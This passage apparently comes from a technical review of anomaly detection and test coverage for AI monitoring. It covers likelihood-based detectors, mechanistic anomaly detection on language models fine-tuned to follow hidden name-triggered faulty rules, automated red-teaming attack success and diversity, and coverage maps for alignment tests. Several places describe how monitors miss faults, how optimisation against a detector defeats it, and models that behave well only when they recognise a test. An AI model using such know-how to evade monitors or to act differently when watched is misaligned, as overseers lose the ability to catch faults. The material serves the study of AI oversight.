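*Typical sets.* Images of house numbers might lie where the model's density is high but its samples almost never fall, like the centre of a Gaussian in many dimensions. This would explain why the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test for batches of images. They average the negative log density over the training images and over the new batch, then take the absolute difference between the two averages. To set a threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from normal images kept out of training, and find the difference that 99% of those batches stay below.

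With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. But it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other subjects. A flow trained on faces gave CIFAR photographs almost the same densities as faces, leaving too little difference for the test to detect. Results also depended on the type of model. With models trained on images of clothing, the test flagged every batch of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, when it used Glow, but only 1% of those batches when it used PixelCNN.

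Batch testing works well for checking whether a new model version has changed the whole stream of outputs. It is much worse at catching a single bad output, because one output in a batch of 25 shifts the batch average by only 1/25 of its own deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested single images and reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, flagging low likelihood with a PixelCNN-type model gave 0.16, far worse than guessing. Flagging likelihoods that were unusual in either direction gave 0.69. They then fitted a plain Gaussian to the pixels, with no neural network, and the same two methods gave 0.02 and 0.76, so the failure of the low-likelihood method isn't specific to deep networks.

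*Entropy of the data.* Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If a model P rates data from a source Q, then

average log-likelihood = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how badly the model fits the new data, and the entropy, H(Q), measures how varied those data are. The average log-likelihood is minus the sum of the two. Suppose the normal images have an entropy of 10,000 bits and a divergence of 200 bits, for an average log-likelihood of −10,200 bits. A simpler collection with an entropy of 7,000 bits and a divergence of 2,000 bits averages −9,000 bits, which is higher even though its divergence is ten times as large.

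The identity also suggests subtracting the log-likelihood under a second, more general model R as a remedy. The entropy appears in both terms, so it cancels, leaving KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P). One version uses the size of a compressed image file in place of the second model. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a PixelCNN-type model, this version raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and house numbers to 0.86. When the normal images came from TinyImageNet, a more varied collection, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for house numbers and 0.39 for CIFAR-10, so cancelling the entropy is not enough.

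*Model error.* The identity always holds, but it doesn't explain why the model's misfit on house numbers is so small, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who ran no experiments, concede. If house numbers could never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give them zero likelihood. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple example of how such errors arise. A single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters peaks between them, where there are no data.

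Wang and colleagues looked for errors in models' density estimates using an image generator whose true density they could approximate. They trained two models on 80,000 of its images and made outliers by setting half of the generator's hidden numbers to zero, which should give the outliers a higher density. Both models assigned the outliers higher likelihoods than normal images, as a correct model would, but one separated the two groups much less clearly than the true density did. A high likelihood for an outlier can therefore be correct, but a model can also get the density wrong where it had no training data.

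*Choice of prior.* The prior is the simple distribution, usually one Gaussian, to which a flow maps its data. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) points out that an invertible, continuous function can't split a single Gaussian into separate clusters, so the flow assigns fairly high density to the space between them. In a two-dimensional example, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for normal points and −4.87 for points between the clusters. With a two-peaked prior, the average for points between the clusters fell to −40.11.

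In a test with trousers and sneakers as normal data, the two-peaked prior lowered Glow's average log-likelihood for handwritten digits from −1,372 to −2,680. But someone first had to assign each training image to a peak, by label or by clustering. The CIFAR-10 tests used only small, sorted subsets, and the effect on Glow was still limited. An operator whose normal traffic falls into thousands of overlapping kinds would find this method very hard to apply.

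*Low-dimensional data.* *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) notes that a region with a tiny volume can have an enormous density and hardly any probability. Suppose a model puts all but a millionth of its probability on a cluster 1 unit wide in each of 100 dimensions, and the last millionth on a cluster 0.1 wide in 50 of those dimensions and 1 wide in the rest. The second cluster has 10^50 times less volume, so it is about 10^44 times as dense, yet a million samples would include about one point from it. The paper therefore combines likelihood with an estimate of intrinsic dimension around each image, and reports results that match or beat the best earlier ones for the same models.

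These explanations are compatible, and several may apply at once. *Resultant* (2024) still called the fundamental reasons unresolved, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) returns to entropy. Someone building a monitor doesn't need to resolve the question, because under all of these explanations a high likelihood does not show that an item is normal. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about changes of variable separately supports the same conclusion.

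### How detectors compute their scores

A *likelihood* score is the negative log-probability that a model trained on normal data assigns to the new item. For text, the log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the tokens before it. This sum is usually divided by the number of tokens, because otherwise long answers would score as anomalous just for being long. A *typicality* score is the absolute difference between the likelihood score and its average over normal items.

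The other common scores work on vectors, such as embeddings. *Mahalanobis distance* requires the mean μ of the reference vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. The distance of a new vector x is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The software measures how far x lies from the mean along each independent direction of variation, divides by the standard deviation in that direction, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root to get D. The log density of a Gaussian fitted to the same vectors is a constant minus D²/2, so ranking items from least to most likely gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest D.

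*k-nearest-neighbour distance* ignores the mean. The software computes the distance from the new item to every reference item and reports the kth smallest.

The *local outlier factor* measures how isolated an item is compared with its neighbours. The software finds the item's k nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, it takes the distance to the item or the distance to the neighbour's own kth nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. The average of these distances is the item's spacing. The software computes each neighbour's spacing in the same way, then multiplies the item's spacing by the average of 1/spacing over the neighbours. A result near 1 means the item is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a result well above 1 means it is more isolated.

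These scores can give completely different results for the same data. Suppose one number describes each answer. The reference data are five stock refusals at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and five essays at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The mean of all ten is 7.1 and the standard deviation is about 7.2. Three new answers arrive, and k is 2.

| New answer | Mahalanobis distance | Typicality (one Gaussian) | Distance to 2nd neighbour | Local outlier factor |
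|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, just outside the refusals | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 7, in the gap | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 13, among the essays | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The answer at 7 resembles nothing in the reference data, and its neighbour distance is by far the largest. But its Mahalanobis distance is almost zero because it lies next to the mean. Typicality also ranks it first among the three, but the reference essay at 18 scores 0.65, so a threshold low enough to flag the answer at 7 would also flag that normal essay.

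The answer at 1 has the smallest neighbour distance but the largest local outlier factor, because the refusals are so tightly packed that even a small departure is unusual. It might be a refusal with an extra courtesy, or one that has been tampered with. The local outlier factor is useful here if the operator's stock phrases must never change, but a nuisance if the wording is allowed to vary. Hubs can distort both neighbour-based scores.

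### From images to text

The likelihood ratio can be applied to language models fairly directly. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a text's probability under a model fine-tuned on the normal data with its probability under the same model before fine-tuning. Rare names and awkward phrasing lower both probabilities, so their effects largely cancel in the ratio.

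Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its customers' questions. The log-probability of an oddly worded question about an overdraft might rise from −120 to −90, while that of a request for a short poem might fall from −60 to −65. The overdraft question is still the less likely of the two under the fine-tuned model, so a detector using that likelihood alone would rank it as more anomalous. A detector using the ratio of the likelihoods after and before fine-tuning would correctly rank the poem request as more anomalous, because fine-tuning made it less likely. The ratio helps to keep an assistant on its subject, but it is much less useful for detecting a wrong answer to an ordinary question, since fine-tuning may have made that sort of sentence more likely.

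### Familiar answers for unfamiliar reasons

A model can produce the same output in different ways. A model that reviews software might reply "No problems found" because it checked the code, or because it read a comment in the file that the chief engineer had already approved it. Neither a detector nor a person can tell these cases apart from the reply alone.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, monitors the model's internal activity instead. An operator collects cases in which she trusts both the answer and the reason for it, and records the model's internal activity in each. The detector then flags later cases in which the activity differs from that record. Nobody has to understand the activity or guess in advance which cue might mislead the model.

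Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detection on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, school science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The faulty rules often give the right answer, so the output looks normal in many Bob cases.

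An earlier version of these tasks used only the two names, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in each group. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with 4 of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with the 12 other names from each group. Detection was worse or no better on every task but one, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

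The researchers tried many internal features:

- activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer;
- attributions, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head (one of the components that carry information between tokens) produced a different output, such as its average;
- probe shifts, which estimate how far such changes would mislead a simple predictor of the model's answer;
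- features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many parts, few of them active at once;
- the outputs of a normalizing flow fitted to the activations.

The anomaly scores were mostly based on Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor. Of two further detectors, one used a classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements, and the other measured how much an answer changed when the question was rephrased.

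With Mistral, the local outlier factor gave an average AUROC of about 0.85 whether it used activations, attributions or probe shifts. The misconception classifier reached 0.64, and rephrasing scored 0.51, no better than guessing. With Llama, activations gave 0.76 and attributions 0.73. Using the flow's density as the anomaly score gave only 0.58, while Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's outputs gave 0.74.

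The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for activations and the local outlier factor, combined across layers:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 (quirk not learned) | 1.00 |
| Squaring | no result | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
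| Hemispheres | 0.85 | 0.58 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| School science | 0.62 | 0.57 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | 0.56 (quirk not learned) |

In some combinations the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no odd behaviour to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded these combinations, but their average of 0.76 for Llama matches the table only if these are included. Without them, the average is 0.84. The paper's two lists of the tasks Llama failed to learn also differ, and the table uses the one given with the results. Mistral still does better on the five tasks that both models learned, at 0.93 against 0.80, mainly because of city populations. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence that more capable models are harder to monitor, a possibility that Johnston and colleagues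 raise with suitable caution.

The most encouraging result is that the detector could detect unusual behaviour even when the faulty rule gives the correct answer, as the method is meant to do. For Mistral, applying the local outlier factor to activations gave an AUROC of 0.84 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method agree, and 0.81 where they disagree.

But the detector may have responded to the type of name rather than the reasoning. On modular addition, Mistral had not learned to behave differently depending on the name, yet the detector still separated the two groups almost perfectly. On sentiment, Llama's behaviour did depend on the name, but the detector did no better than guessing. A large difference in behaviour usually made detection easier.

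The science questions show how an unrelated change can distort a detector's scores. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions used for fitting and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions, so a normal test case could look unusual only because its answer was "false". Several detectors scored below 0.5 on these questions, meaning they tended to rate the normal cases as stranger than the faulty ones.

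Using several detectors at once may add little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, 0.99 with that of a count of new sparse features, and only 0.60 with that of a detector based on attributions. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, detection on Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.96 with attributions, compared with 0.51 with activations. Simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve the average, however, so an operator would need a way to tell which to trust for a given task.

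An AUROC of 0.85 is also less useful for detecting rare faults than it sounds. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches only about 20% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one output in 1,000 is anomalous, about 2% of the outputs it flags would be actual anomalies. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may work as weak detectors in low-stakes settings, but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

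These tests use yes-or-no questions, whereas an agent's trajectory can include dozens of calls to the model, so a monitor has to combine their scores. Suppose normal steps have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one step in a 30-step run scores 6. That step raises the run's average by only 0.2, about one standard deviation of such averages, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Using the highest score instead would catch the step, but if each normal step independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a normal 30-step run has a 26% chance of at least one. A threshold that works for single answers would therefore have to be much stricter for agents.

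### Unusual does not mean harmful

All these scores measure how far an item differs from reference data. Critics object that operators want to know whether an output is harmful, which the scores don't measure. Most unusual outputs are harmless, and a detector can miss the many harmful ones that look ordinary. The reference data may even contain the fault. If an assistant has always flattered its users, a detector is more likely to flag its first frank answer than further flattery.

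The image experiments support the objection. Wang and colleagues built a test that predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, subtracts the prediction, and checks whether the remainders are still correlated. Using only linear prediction, it separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95. They then used as outliers CIFAR-100 photographs of kinds of object that don't appear in CIFAR-10. These look similar to the CIFAR-10 photographs but show different things, and the linear test's AUROC fell to 0.60. The standard benchmark had mostly measured texture rather than subject. A test on text could mislead in the same way if the faulty answers were longer or came from a different website.

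One reply is that a flag can be useful without establishing that an output is bad. Johnston and colleagues suggest using flags to start an investigation or to discard doubtful examples from training. Suppose a service produces ten million outputs a day, 100 of them bad, and the most unusual 1% include 30 of the bad ones. Reviewers who read at random from that 1% find a bad output about once in 3,300, compared with once in 100,000 in the whole stream. This makes searching much more efficient, but blocking every flagged output would be a terrible rule because nearly all of them are fine. The other 70 bad outputs look ordinary and may be of a different kind, so reviewers still need to sample the rest at random.

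Another reply is to measure difference in something more closely tied to the fault. Mechanistic anomaly detection does this by comparing how the model reached an answer with how it reached its answers in trusted cases. This is right in principle, but an unfamiliar way of reaching an answer can also be a good one. If a model finds a shorter proof, for example, its internal activity may differ from the trusted cases for that reason alone.

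Operators can also give the detector information about the faults they fear. Wang and colleagues found no test that worked best everywhere, and suggested designing tests for particular problems using prior knowledge of the likely outliers. A detector designed this way may miss faults nobody thought of.

A milder option is to give the detector unlabelled new data as well as the trusted cases. For Mistral, finding directions in which the new activations vary more than the trusted ones raised the average AUROC to 0.94. But Bob cases were common in that new data. If only one output in 100,000 were faulty, the faults would hardly change the overall variation, and most of the improvement would probably disappear.

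Sometimes an input is a problem simply because it is different. Wang and colleagues give the example of X-ray images from different hospitals, whose small technical differences can make a diagnostic model less reliable. An alarm about an unfamiliar scanner is useful even if nobody has done anything wrong, because the operator has no evidence yet that the model works on its images.

Detectors can also perform worse when developers or attackers optimise a system to look normal. A detector is therefore likely to score higher in laboratory tests on data chosen without regard to it than against an opponent who knows about it.

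## Studies of test coverage

A tester who tries to cover a space of situations usually doesn't know where the faults are, unlike a researcher in a laboratory experiment. She has a coverage score and wants to infer from it how many failures remain.

That inference is hard because failures can remain both in the situations she has tested and in those she hasn't. A chatbot may answer one question about insulin correctly and the next one incorrectly, even though both fall under the same item on her list. The 3/n rule doesn't help because it requires a random sample, and she picks her tests deliberately. Researchers can still check whether higher coverage is associated with finding more failures, and the answer depends on how they define coverage.

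### Combinations of described features

Suppose a tester describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is in a hurry and whether the agent can send email. These features have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. This means that for any two features, at least one test has both, one has neither, one has only the first, and one has only the second.

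Every feature is absent from the first of the eight tests. Each feature is present in exactly four of the other seven, and no two features have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for 20 features. Any two sets of four out of seven must overlap, so any two features appear together in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each feature also appears in a test without the other.

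Testers call such a table a covering array. It finds every failure that depends on one or two features, provided the system always fails when the values responsible occur together. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives evidence that most failures in ordinary software are of this kind. In studies from 1999 to 2004, Rick Kuhn and colleagues found that most failures depended on one or two parameters, and progressively fewer on three or more. In a web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single value, and almost 90% on three or fewer.

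Testing every pair of values is not enough to find all faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which testing all pairs could have found between 50% and 97% of faults. It also describes a medical device error that occurred only when four conditions were met at once, including a dose given on demand and exactly 31 days elapsed. In NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, which summarises six studies, the largest number of conditions that any failure needed was between four and six. NIST therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six values, but calls the data "certainly not conclusive". In one of the studies, the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

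Testing every combination of six values is practical when features are yes-or-no. By a simple probability bound, about 1,130 random tests of the 20 features, or about 0.1% of all possible tests, have at least a 95% chance of containing every such combination. But if each feature has ten values, any six features have a million combinations, and each test contains only one of them, so the tester needs at least a million tests.

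The records behind the rule contain only failures that somebody noticed and traced. A failure that needs ten conditions at once would rarely happen and would be hard to explain, so the records could easily omit it. The rule may also hold partly because programmers seldom join many conditions in one "if" statement. A language model's answers don't follow from such statements, and many small influences on them can add up.

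Suppose a chatbot complies with a harmful request only when at least 18 of 20 persuasive features are present. Only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations meet this condition, so the 1,130 random tests have about a 20% chance of including one, even though they almost certainly include every combination of six values. A single test with all 20 features present would find this fault, so it makes sense to add extreme cases to a covering array.

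Because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, a tester may also have to run each test many times. If a bad combination produces a bad answer 1% of the time, she needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A covering array does not reduce that number.

### Activity inside the network

A tester can use the model's own parts as the list of things to cover, instead of listing features. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test covers. Each neuron outputs a number for each input, and a test covers the neuron if that number exceeds a chosen threshold.

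Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the network runs much the same code on every input. In the paper's experiment, ten randomly picked inputs ran all of the code but covered less than 34% of the neurons.

The analogy between code coverage and neuron coverage is weaker than it looks. A faulty line of code can cause a failure only when it runs, so tests that never run the line can't reveal the fault. In a network, a wrong answer usually comes from a pattern of activity across many neurons. Two tests that each activate a different half of the neurons reach 100% coverage but try only two patterns.

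Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a link between coverage and quality in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks, attacked each by three methods that make small changes to an image until the network misclassifies it, and retrained each network on the results of each attack. They found only limited rank correlation between eight coverage criteria and measures of robustness, and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness.

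A correlation across networks doesn't show the effect of deliberately seeking coverage. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested this more directly by generating tests with DeepHunter, a tool that seeks higher coverage, and retraining networks on them. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise with coverage. DeepHunter was also less effective than projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error.

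The most direct experiment is by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* They added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to existing attack algorithms. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural, and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the successes others had reported. Coverage tools often search for adversarial inputs as they go, and that search probably found the faults, regardless of coverage.

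These experiments mostly count adversarial examples as faults, which is a narrow definition. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated several coverage criteria with the number of faults that subsets of tests revealed, and also found the criteria to be poor indicators. It measured the diversity of the inputs instead.

### Successors to neuron coverage

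Newer criteria use more of the information in a network's activity. Surprise coverage measures how far the network's activity on each test is from its activity on the training data, divides the range of distances into buckets, and counts the buckets that the tests reach. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes NLC, which adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, individually and together, across the tests, without using thresholds or buckets.

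Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds a test, which a coverage score should never do. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it ends at 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first and at 100 if 10 and −10 come first. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real image collections 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest for the same images. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

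They also argue that a suite that finds more faults need not have higher coverage. A suite of only strange cases could find many faults and leave ordinary use untested. They recommend judging coverage criteria by whether they help find faults, either real or planted by researchers, and note that no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists yet.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied these criteria to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version had a small change that made the model misclassify it, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". The other had a similar change that the model still classified correctly, such as "Htow" for "How". If coverage tracks errors, adding the misclassified versions to the original texts should raise coverage much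 more than adding the correctly classified ones.

Adding wrongly classified texts could raise a coverage score a lot. In Llama 2, for example, a score that counts neurons pushed outside their usual range rose from 45% to 68%. But across the study, texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than texts that didn't, so the scores were responding to new inputs whether or not the model got them wrong. The scores tracked variety better than errors, rising as expected with the spread of the texts in 26 of 33 set-ups and with the balance of categories in 30.

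Using coverage to guide the search for errors produced slightly more successful adversarial texts, an increase of 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. The coverage score also depends heavily on the threshold. The original texts covered 83% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.75 and all of them at 0.25, where no further test could improve the score. These models are small and old by current standards, but a larger model requires more computation and its score is no easier to interpret. No successor to this measure has become standard for language models, and most testers look only at inputs and outputs.

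### Variety in automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. In automated red-teaming, another model writes the attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success may keep repeating the first trick that works, so some methods also reward variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several, including Rainbow Teaming, which searches for attacks that are both effective and different from one another, and a "curiosity-driven" method that adds a reward for novelty.

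One way to measure the variety of attacks is to count the categories they cover. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories its attacks trigger. This score is easy to understand, but six successful attacks, one in each category, are enough to reach the maximum. The paper sensibly also reports the rate at which its method discovers distinct vulnerabilities.

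A more detailed list of categories takes more tests to cover. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which attacks software agents, combines risk categories with attack strategies. As it generated more attacks, it kept covering more of these combinations, and the number of successful attacks also kept growing. Coverage that is still rising is useful evidence that the search is unfinished, for much the same reason as a high Good–Turing estimate. The result doesn't show that varying the attacks finds more faults than adding more of them, because the variety and number of attacks grew together.

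The other common measure is distance between embeddings. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of successful attacks for each goal, with a lower average meaning more variety. The attackers were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful attacks. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. Among the trained models, however, the more successful ones also produced more varied successful attacks.

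Average cosine similarity over pairs can make a set with only two distinct attacks look more varied than a set with 100. Suppose one set holds 50 copies each of two attacks whose embeddings are perpendicular. Nearly half of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.495. Another set holds 100 different attacks, each with a cosine of 0.5 to every other, so its average is 0.5. A lower average is taken to mean more variety, so the first set scores as slightly more varied.

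A measure that counts clusters avoids that mistake, but it can be too easy to satisfy. Kim and colleagues grouped the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into 40 clusters, so by this measure 40 images, one from each cluster, would cover the variety of the whole set. But 40 random tests have only a 4% chance of finding a fault that affects one image in 1,000.

*OpenRT* (2026) compared many attack methods and found that variety and success do not always go together. Mousetrap succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while TreeAttack, which the paper classes as high-diversity, succeeded 11% of the time. Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001 for diversity, although it is designed to find varied attacks. Either this implementation failed to find them or the measure missed their variety, and in both cases a method's name does not guarantee coverage.

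Success rates don't show whether varied attacks reveal new types of failure, because a method can succeed nearly every time by exploiting a single weakness. A fair experiment would give two attackers the same number of attempts, reward only one for variety, and have people sort the successful attacks by the weakness exploited, ignoring wording. Until researchers do this across several models, the case for rewarding variety is mostly that an attacker who uses only one method will miss any fault that method can't reach. This is a good reason to want some variety, but testers can't use it to decide how much effort to put into it.

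### Coverage-driven verification

Chip designers and makers of self-driving vehicles combine several of these ideas in coverage-driven verification. Engineers choose dimensions they expect to matter, such as weather and road type, and divide the combinations into buckets. Software generates random tests that satisfy set constraints, feeds them to the system, checks its responses and records which buckets the tests reached. The engineers then look at the empty buckets and the failures, adjust the generator and run it again.

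A high score in such a system can come from useless tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated a car driving along a two-lane road with pedestrians on the pavements. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian got in the car's way while the car could still avoid a collision. Franco-Vivo tested six kinds of pedestrian, in groups of one to five, for five runs of 100 tests each.

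| How the pedestrian decides | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| At random, within limits | 5.6% | 29.8% |
| Crosses when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| As above, but only one of the group crosses | 11.2% | 34.0% |
| Learned by trial and error | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| Plans ahead | 14.1% | 37.0% |

The purely random pedestrians had by far the highest action coverage, a measure of how varied their actions were, but they produced the fewest interesting tests. The measure did not account for whether an action challenged the car, so their erratic movements raised the score without creating dangerous moments.

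The study's design may exaggerate the contrast. The software stopped a test as soon as it became interesting, so the better pedestrians had less time to do anything else. The study also left out whether the car passed. A random pedestrian took about a seventh of the computing time of one that had learned by trial and error, so a tester with a very fast simulator might still do well with many random tests.

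### A coverage map for alignment

One of the originators of coverage-driven verification proposed applying it to alignment training in a 2026 post on the blog of Foretellix, a company that works on testing self-driving vehicles. He builds on a method from Anthropic that trains a model on documents about its principles and on stories of AI characters who follow them. He suggests measuring coverage by the type of temptation, what the agent knows, complicating factors, the agent's role, the severity of the situation, and the principle at stake. For example, one category might be situations in which an AI chief executive could profit by misbehaving.

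Developers would write stories for each bucket, train the model on them, and test it in simulations drawn from the same buckets. When the model failed, they would vary the failing case to find how far the problem extends, then train the model on the whole area. They would repeat the tests after the model had learned long tasks by reinforcement learning, because that might undo the earlier training.

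If each of the six dimensions had ten values, there would be a million full combinations. Foretellix suggests starting with single dimensions or pairs and choosing everything else at random. Each of the 15 pairs would have 100 combinations of values, so a map of the pairs would have only 1,500 buckets.

In an illustrative table in the proposal, the bucket for profit and an AI chief executive has 23% coverage and a 0.5% failure rate, while the bucket for self-preservation and an AI assistant has 100% coverage and a 1.1% failure rate. Coverage is the share of planned runs that have been completed. If the plan was 1,000 runs, the first bucket has had 230, with about one failure, and its true failure rate could be as high as 2%. It may therefore look safer only because it has had fewer tests. Because the runs within a bucket are random, coverage helps to estimate the remaining failures, at least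 for situations like those the simulator generates.

No experiment yet shows that the method improves alignment. Foretellix describes the proposal as a "methodology import argument, not a result" and says its case for alignment relies on analogy. The company works in the field whose methods it recommends.

### Dimensions that nobody listed

The main objection to any coverage map is that it contains only the dimensions its designers thought of. If nobody has considered that an AI chief executive might fix prices with a competitor, the map will have no bucket for that behaviour and can reach 100% without testing for it. The proposal largely accepts this objection. It calls such gaps "spec bugs" and says that nobody can list them all in advance and that some will stay hidden until testers add new dimensions to the simulation.

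It replies that testers should keep changing the map. They can read antitrust cases and governance scandals for ideas, or copy the map, add a dimension on a hunch, and discard the copy if they find nothing. After release, they can check which buckets real use falls into. A follow-up, Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), lists looking for missing checks and situations as a separate requirement.

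Random variation is better at finding some gaps than others. It can reveal an unlisted interaction between things the simulator already contains. But if the simulated market has no competitors, no number of random runs will reveal price-fixing. If it has competitors but no check for collusion, the model may fix prices in every run without anyone noticing. Finding those gaps depends on people and on evidence from outside the map.

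The score is also an awkward target because the map can change. Suppose tests cover all 1,500 buckets, and someone then adds a seventh dimension with ten possible values. If every existing test has the same value on that dimension, the tests reach only 1,560 of the new map's 2,100 buckets. Coverage falls from 100% to 74%, although the testing is no worse than before. A team rewarded for high coverage would therefore have reason not to look for missing dimensions.

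Long tasks make the problem even harder. An AI chief executive could run many kinds of business, each with its own strategies and ways to misbehave, so even the list of dimensions may never be final. Foretellix calls this "perhaps the hardest problem" and suggests building a separate map for each kind of business, or organising maps by type of harm. Separate maps might work for vending machines and restaurants, but a general-purpose assistant may need more maps than anyone can maintain.

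One reader of the proposal doubted that coverage matters if developers rely on giving a model good character, since more experience doesn't make a chief executive more ethical. The author answered that good character leaves the rules unstated, which gives testers even more reason to find out where it fails. He is right that they need to test for this whatever the training method, but a map organised around known temptations will still be weakest where a model has to rely on its character in a new situation.

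The proposal also makes weaker claims about deliberate opponents, such as an attacker who reuses whatever works or a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Foretellix suggests randomising the details that give tests away, but admits that this won't defeat a sufficiently capable model that is already misaligned. *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) likewise expresses much less confidence that its field's tools can help with strategic deception.

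## Experiments on estimating behaviour too rare to observe directly

Random sampling can estimate how often failures happen, which a coverage score can't, but it is slow when failures are rare. If a behaviour has probability p, then n independent samples contain about np instances of it, give or take √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 instances, which requires about 100/p samples, or 10^8 for a one-in-a-million behaviour. By the 3/n rule, three million samples with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about one in a million on the failure rate, but they are too few to distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in ten billion.

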